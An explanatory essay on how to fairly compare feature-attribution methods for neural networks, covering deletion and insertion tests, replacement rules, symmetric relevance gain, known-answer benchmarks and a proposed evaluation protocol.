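A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels, which might be zeros, the average colour, a blurred copy of the image or random noise.

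*Back to the Baseline* reports a large test of how much the replacement rule matters. The researchers used over 15 methods to explain a ResNet50 classifier's predictions on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and scored the explanations under 11 rules. Some rules added noise, some filled every gap with a single value, some averaged or shuffled nearby pixels, and some kept part of the image's frequency spectrum. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly from one rule to the next, and was equally unstable for a vision transformer. A researcher who tries several rules could therefore find one that favours their preferred method.

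The insertion ranking looked much more stable on the ResNet50, but worryingly, this was because most of the score came from images unlike the training data. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, which resembles nothing in that data. The researchers measured how unusual each image was by the distance between its network activations and those of its nearest neighbour in the training data. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

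Explainers may therefore score well on an insertion test mainly because their top-ranked pixels quickly turn a strange image into a familiar one. All the replacement rules start from strange images, which would explain why they agree. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right. On the vision transformer, even the insertion ranking varied somewhat.

### How the replacement rule picks the winner

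In a deep network it is hard to trace why a rule favours a method, but in a linear model the reason is simple. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

On a linear model, the deletion score is lowest when the features that cause the largest drops in the model's output are deleted first. These drops equal the attributions of Integrated Gradients when it uses the same reference, r, as the deletion test. So no explainer can score better on this test than Integrated Gradients with that reference.

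*Back to the Baseline* contains two propositions about which methods rank features best under a given test. If the test replaces features with zeros, Integrated Gradients from zero, gradient × input, occlusion and RISE give the best rankings. If the test adds random noise to the features, the gradient and SmoothGrad are supposed to give the best rankings. The capital model, C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂, shows how the best method changes with the test.

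| What the test does to an investment | Drop in output, first investment | Drop in output, second investment | Ranking with the best deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 105,000 | 10,000 | first on top |
| Sets it to the average investor's amount | 42,000 | −20,000 | first on top |
| Lowers it by one dollar | 1.05 | 10 | second on top |
| Adds a random amount between 0 and 1 dollar | −0.525 on average | −5 on average | first on top |

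Integrated Gradients from zero ranks the first investment highest, while the gradient ranks the second investment highest. Integrated Gradients therefore scores better when the test sets investments to zero, and the gradient scores better when the test lowers them by a dollar. Both tests work correctly, but one measures the effect of removing an investment entirely and the other measures the effect of reducing it slightly.

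The last row of the table contradicts the second proposition, which uses the same noise. Noise between 0 and 1 averages ½, so adding it to feature i raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average. Adding it to the features with the largest weights first therefore gives the highest, and so the worst, deletion score. The proposition is correct if the noise lowers the features on average, as in the row above. It also holds for positive weights if the test counts large changes in either direction as better.

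The proof for zeros has a smaller error. The i-th feature that the test removes is still present at i − 1 of the steps, so its contribution should have the coefficient i − 1. The published formula has n − i + 1 instead, which would put the smallest contributions first, but the stated ranking is correct. Neither error affects the ResNet50 results or the general point that the best explainer depends on the rule.

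### The search for a neutral replacement

One response is to look for a replacement that favours no method. *Back to the Baseline* sets two conditions for it. The replacement should remove the information in the pixels it covers, and should not produce off-distribution images. None of the existing rules the paper tested met both. Rules that removed more information produced images that were further off-distribution. For most rules, the network made confident predictions even about an image made entirely of replacement values.

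Image generators that fill gaps realistically have a different problem, which is that they can restore the evidence the test removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. When the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. If the test removes the dog, the generator fills that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence for "husky".

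The researchers instead computed an image for each network that brings the activations just before the final layer to zero. This image removed information more efficiently than the standard rules and stayed closer to the training data. But it is still a reference, and on a linear model, again no method could beat Integrated Gradients computed from the same image. It also resembles the implicit reference in Grad-CAM, which compares late activations with zero.

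Other researchers avoid strange images by changing the data or the model. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses synthetic pictures of birds from which whole body parts can be removed, leaving a changed bird instead of a grey patch. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) studies tests that retrain the model on inputs with features removed. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the retrained model may rely on different features from the model being explained. *FunnyBirds* still requires a second image for every comparison, though a missing body part has a much clearer meaning than a grey patch.

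### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, accept that replacement rules differ and try to cancel their effect. They begin with an example in which the rankings disagree. The table shows how three methods rank when the test fills gaps from a random training image or with a diffusion model (an image generator), and when it removes the most or the least influential features first.

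| Source of the replacement | Features removed first | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | most influential | Integrated Gradients | LRP | gradient |
| Training image | least influential | LRP | gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | most influential | LRP | gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | least influential | Integrated Gradients | LRP | gradient |

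Integrated Gradients comes first in two of the four tests and last in the other two. To find out why, Blücher and colleagues removed features at random and recorded how much confidence in the original class the network kept. This depended most on the source of the replacement values, and less on the model and the size and shape of the removed patches. When they sorted the tests by this remaining confidence, tests that ranked the methods similarly ended up near each other. Removing the most influential features first gave useful results at one end of the scale, and removing the least influential first did so at the other.

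They therefore combine the two orders in a score called symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = average output when the least influential features go first − average output when the most influential go first

The subtraction cancels any effect that the replacement values have on both averages. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing features.

SRG equals insertion minus deletion, because removing the least influential features first produces the same images as an insertion test, in reverse order. It therefore also equals the DiffID score that Kim and colleagues used. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses this difference as its main score. It computes the score on 1,000 images with two choices of replacement, because a single choice might give misleading results.

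The consistency did not hold in a wider test. *Back to the Baseline* computed SRG for 12 methods under ten replacement rules, using 14,000 explanations, and found the rankings as unstable as before. The paper suggests that the 40 earlier variants lacked rules that remove a lot of information.

The capital model shows why subtraction can't solve the problem in general. With two features, SRG depends only on the drop from replacing the top-ranked investment minus the drop from replacing the other. If the test replaces investments with zero, ranking the first investment higher gives 105,000 − 10,000 = 95,000, and the opposite ranking gives −95,000. If the test instead lowers each investment by a dollar, the two rankings give −8.95 and 8.95, so which ranking scores better still depends on the replacement value, as it did with deletion alone.

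Some experiments do find stable results. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on four types of network. They replaced removed pixels with black by default, and report the same trends with blur, uniform noise and other replacements. This doesn't contradict the ResNet50 results, because individual methods can swap places while a trend persists, and because they used scores of their own design. It suggests that the effect of the replacement rule depends on the methods and the score, which is a reason to measure it each time.

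### When two explainers answer different questions

Even with a perfect replacement rule, explainers could still disagree. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that explainers disagree mainly because they measure effects in different ways, and less because some are better than others. They sort the methods into four groups: those that measure sensitivity, those with a fixed reference (such as gradient × input), those with a user-chosen reference, and those based on Shapley values.

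One simulation trains a network to predict the sum of four features, one of them squared. The second feature has a coefficient of 1 and an average value of 2. The gradient assigns it a value close to 1 in every case. Gradient × input assigns it about 2 on average, and Integrated Gradients, with the average input as its reference, assigns it values centred near zero. All three results are correct, but ranking the features by the size of these values would put this feature in a different place for each method.

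Koenen and Wright found a related pattern in data on criminal defendants. For each feature, attributions from the methods that don't rely on plain gradients correlated strongly across people, but the methods often ranked a single person's features differently. Both can happen in a linear model, where changing a feature's reference value shifts everyone's attribution for that feature by the same amount. The correlation stays perfect, but the feature's rank among a person's other features can change.

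Koenen and Wright's standard for attributions is also less neutral than their diagnosis. They hold that a reasonable attribution should at least approximately divide up the prediction, and that in a linear model it should ideally be proportional to wᵢxᵢ. The gradient can't meet this standard because it answers the sensitivity question, and they call it unsuitable for measuring individual effects. But someone deciding where to invest the next dollar needs to know the sensitivity, and would find the gradient suitable.

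Sarpong and Commey suggest treating a disagreement between two methods as substantive only if it remains after a sequence of checks. The first check is that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, such as pixels or whole regions. The second compares their references and how they treat missing features. The third measures each method's approximation error against a run with more computing. They note that the most commonly reported disagreements, such as those between the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, fail these checks because the two methods compute different quantities.

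The scores differ in the same way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break a score down into three choices: which inputs to compare with x, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. They show that any two of three popular scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. On their account, "faithful" only means that an explanation's claim about the model is accurate, and the person using the explanation has to decide what it claims, because a list of numbers doesn't settle that.

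One of the three scores, infidelity, shows how much depends on this. It picks a random change I to the input and checks whether the attributions predict the effect:

infidelity = average of (φ₁I₁ + … + φₙIₙ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

In the capital model, the gradient (1.05, 10) predicts the effect of every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. Integrated Gradients from zero gives attributions of 105,000 and 10,000. These are amounts, but the infidelity formula uses them as rates, so the predicted loss from a one-dollar cut in the first investment is 105,000 dollars. If we first divide each amount by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, Integrated Gradients also has zero infidelity.

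### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid removing features by building a model whose correct explanation they already know. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of such tests, using small handwritten neural networks that each perform one kind of reasoning. The table gives the errors of three methods on four of these networks. Lower is better, and the last row uses a different measure of error from the others.

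| What the network does | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gives a meaning to the value zero | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Computes a logical OR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| Ignores some features | 0.000 | 62.915 | 0.000 |

Gradient × input scores much worse than the two reference-based methods, but Lee and colleagues derived the correct attributions by replacing inputs with a reference value, "in most cases 0". On the capital model, such a test would treat 105,000 and 10,000 as the correct attributions and give the gradient a mean squared error of more than five billion, even though both of its derivatives are right.

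In the second row, the correct attribution of a feature can be non-zero even when its value is zero, as with a heart rate of zero in a medical model. Integrated Gradients can match that attribution with a non-zero reference for the feature, but gradient × input can't, because its reference is fixed at zero. The test is fair if the user wants a comparison with that particular reference. It doesn't assess how well the gradient measures sensitivity, and Lee and colleagues didn't include the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM in their experiments.

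The last row is more useful for comparing the two families. In this network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The correct attribution for these features is zero, both for a gradient and for a comparison with any reference, so the test doesn't favour either family. DeepLIFT's large error came from a software library that applied a normalising step in the wrong place, and it fell to zero once the step was in the right place. Testing against a known answer can thus reveal a software error that a user might otherwise mistake for a weakness of the method.

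A planted cue works similarly. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a particular word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of each explanation fell on that word. On the version of the model that responded to the word more reliably, removing words one at a time scored 1.00, a sampling version of the Shapley value 0.67, and Integrated Gradients 0.04. The scoring uses no replacement values, although each method used a blank as its reference. Integrated Gradients may have done badly because its straight path passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

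Cui and Fan reject removal tests altogether. They argue that information lies in the relations between features, which removal disrupts, and they propose to score an explanation by its attribution error:

attribution error = |φ₁ + … + φₙ − [f(x) − f(x′)]|

The formula contains f(x′), so it is undefined for a method without a reference. Cui and Fan therefore exclude one attention-based method from their comparison, and they write that methods with different references shouldn't, strictly speaking, be compared. Yet they compare their version of Integrated Gradients with ODAM, which has a different, hidden reference. On 1,194 photographs, the average error in the class probability was 0.03 for their version and 0.98 for ODAM.

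A low attribution error also doesn't mean that an explanation is good. If we swapped the two attributions in the capital model, giving 10,000 dollars to the first investment and 105,000 to the second, the sum would still be 115,000 and the error still zero. Dividing the total equally would also give an error of zero. We therefore can't use the score to rank explainers, especially across the two families.

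### A proposed protocol

Each of these tests either contains a reference or covers only part of what users want from an explanation. Together, however, they suggest how to compare the two families more fairly. The following protocol is a proposal, not an established standard:

1. Fix the question that the explanation should answer.
2. Report the coverage of each explainer, then its results on the cases that all the explainers can handle, then its results on all cases.
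3. Give every explainer the same tuning budget.
4. Score the explanations under several replacement rules and with at least one test that replaces nothing.
5. Report the spread of the results and the computing cost.

A fair comparison should first state the question being asked, so that the test doesn't penalise an explainer for answering a different one. The question should specify the output, whether the user wants contributions or sensitivities, and the alternative, if there is one. Elisha and colleagues make a similar demand for image classifiers, where "Why a sports car?" and "Why a sports car and not a convertible?" need different explanations. To test explanations of the second kind, they remove the highlighted pixels and track the gap between the two classes' probabilities.

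The setting in which an explanation is used often narrows the choice of reference. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that applies Baseline Shapley with an approved applicant's profile as the reference and reports the factors with the largest contributions. The official guidance gives two examples of suitable comparisons, one with applicants at or just above the passing score and one with all applicants. It thus supports using other applicants as the reference rather than a row of zeros, but leaves open which applicants to use. The notices should also help people improve their applications, which depends partly on how sensitive the model's output is to changes in each factor, so a fair test would score that purpose separately.

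The second step corrects for cases that are dropped without being reported. Suppose a reference-based explainer has a justified reference for 60 of 100 forecasts and scores 0.80 on those 60, where higher is better. A reference-free explainer scores 0.70 on the same 60 and 0.60 on the other 40.

| Cases counted in these invented results | Reference-based | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 shared cases | 0.80 | 0.70 |
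| All 100, with 0 for a case without a justified reference | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| All 100, with a default reference that scores 0.50 on the other 40 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Comparing two explainers on the cases where both apply shows which works better there, and comparing them on all cases shows which is more useful overall. The second result depends on how researchers count the cases where an explainer doesn't apply, so they should choose a rule before they see any scores. They should also decide in advance which references count as justified, because otherwise they could drop cases where an explainer does badly by rejecting the reference. The same rule should apply to methods that need no reference, since a gradient can't be used on decision trees or when the user asks for shares of a total.

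Researchers should tune every method equally, so that a new method doesn't win only because it was tuned and the old one was left on its default settings. Published comparisons often fall short of this. *Back to the Baseline*, for example, used default settings for all its explanations. If researchers try ten references for Integrated Gradients, they should also try ten noise levels for SmoothGrad. The plain gradient has no settings to tune, so it would not need its ten trials.

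Tuning should use different images and replacement rules from those used in the final test. A removal test can favour a reference that matches its replacement rule, so someone who tunes the reference on one blur test and reports results on another may find that blurred references work best, regardless of what the user wanted to know.

Using several replacement rules in the final test prevents a single rule from biasing the result, as counterfactual prompts did in the benchmark for language-model circuits. The set should include both large replacements, such as zeros or averages, and small shifts, because these favour different families of methods. Researchers should report the results for each rule separately or average the ranks across rules. Averaging the raw scores would hide disagreement between the rules, because in the capital model a drop of 105,000 dollars far outweighs a drop of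 1.05 dollars.

The test without replacement guards against a bias that all the replacement rules might share. It could use irrelevant features or planted cues, and Sarpong and Commey list a third option, which sets the model's trained weights to random values and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a worthless explanation might change too. This check isn't perfectly neutral either, because gradient × input gives zero-valued pixels an attribution of zero under both sets of weights, so its two maps will always agree on those pixels.

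The last step is to check whether a method's lead is larger than the variation between images, random seeds and replacement rules, and how much computing time the lead requires. The version of Integrated Gradients that Cui and Fan favour took about 36 minutes to explain the class probabilities of their 1,194 photographs, while ODAM took 3. Another version, starting from an earlier layer, took almost 170 minutes and had a larger error. Some users would accept a rougher explanation if it took a small fraction of the computing time.

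For the report itself, Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist, which covers much of what a reader would need:

- **The question:** the model and the output explained, the features and any processing of the map, and the reference.
- **The method:** the treatment of missing features, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties that hold, and the approximation error and random seeds.
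- **The evidence:** a randomisation check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

The checklist is for studies that use attributions, and it leaves out two things a comparison needs, coverage and equal tuning. A study can satisfy it with a single faithfulness score. In one of their worked examples, Sarpong and Commey report an insertion score of 0.74 without naming the replacement rule they used. Another researcher would have to guess that rule before comparing a second explainer with the first.
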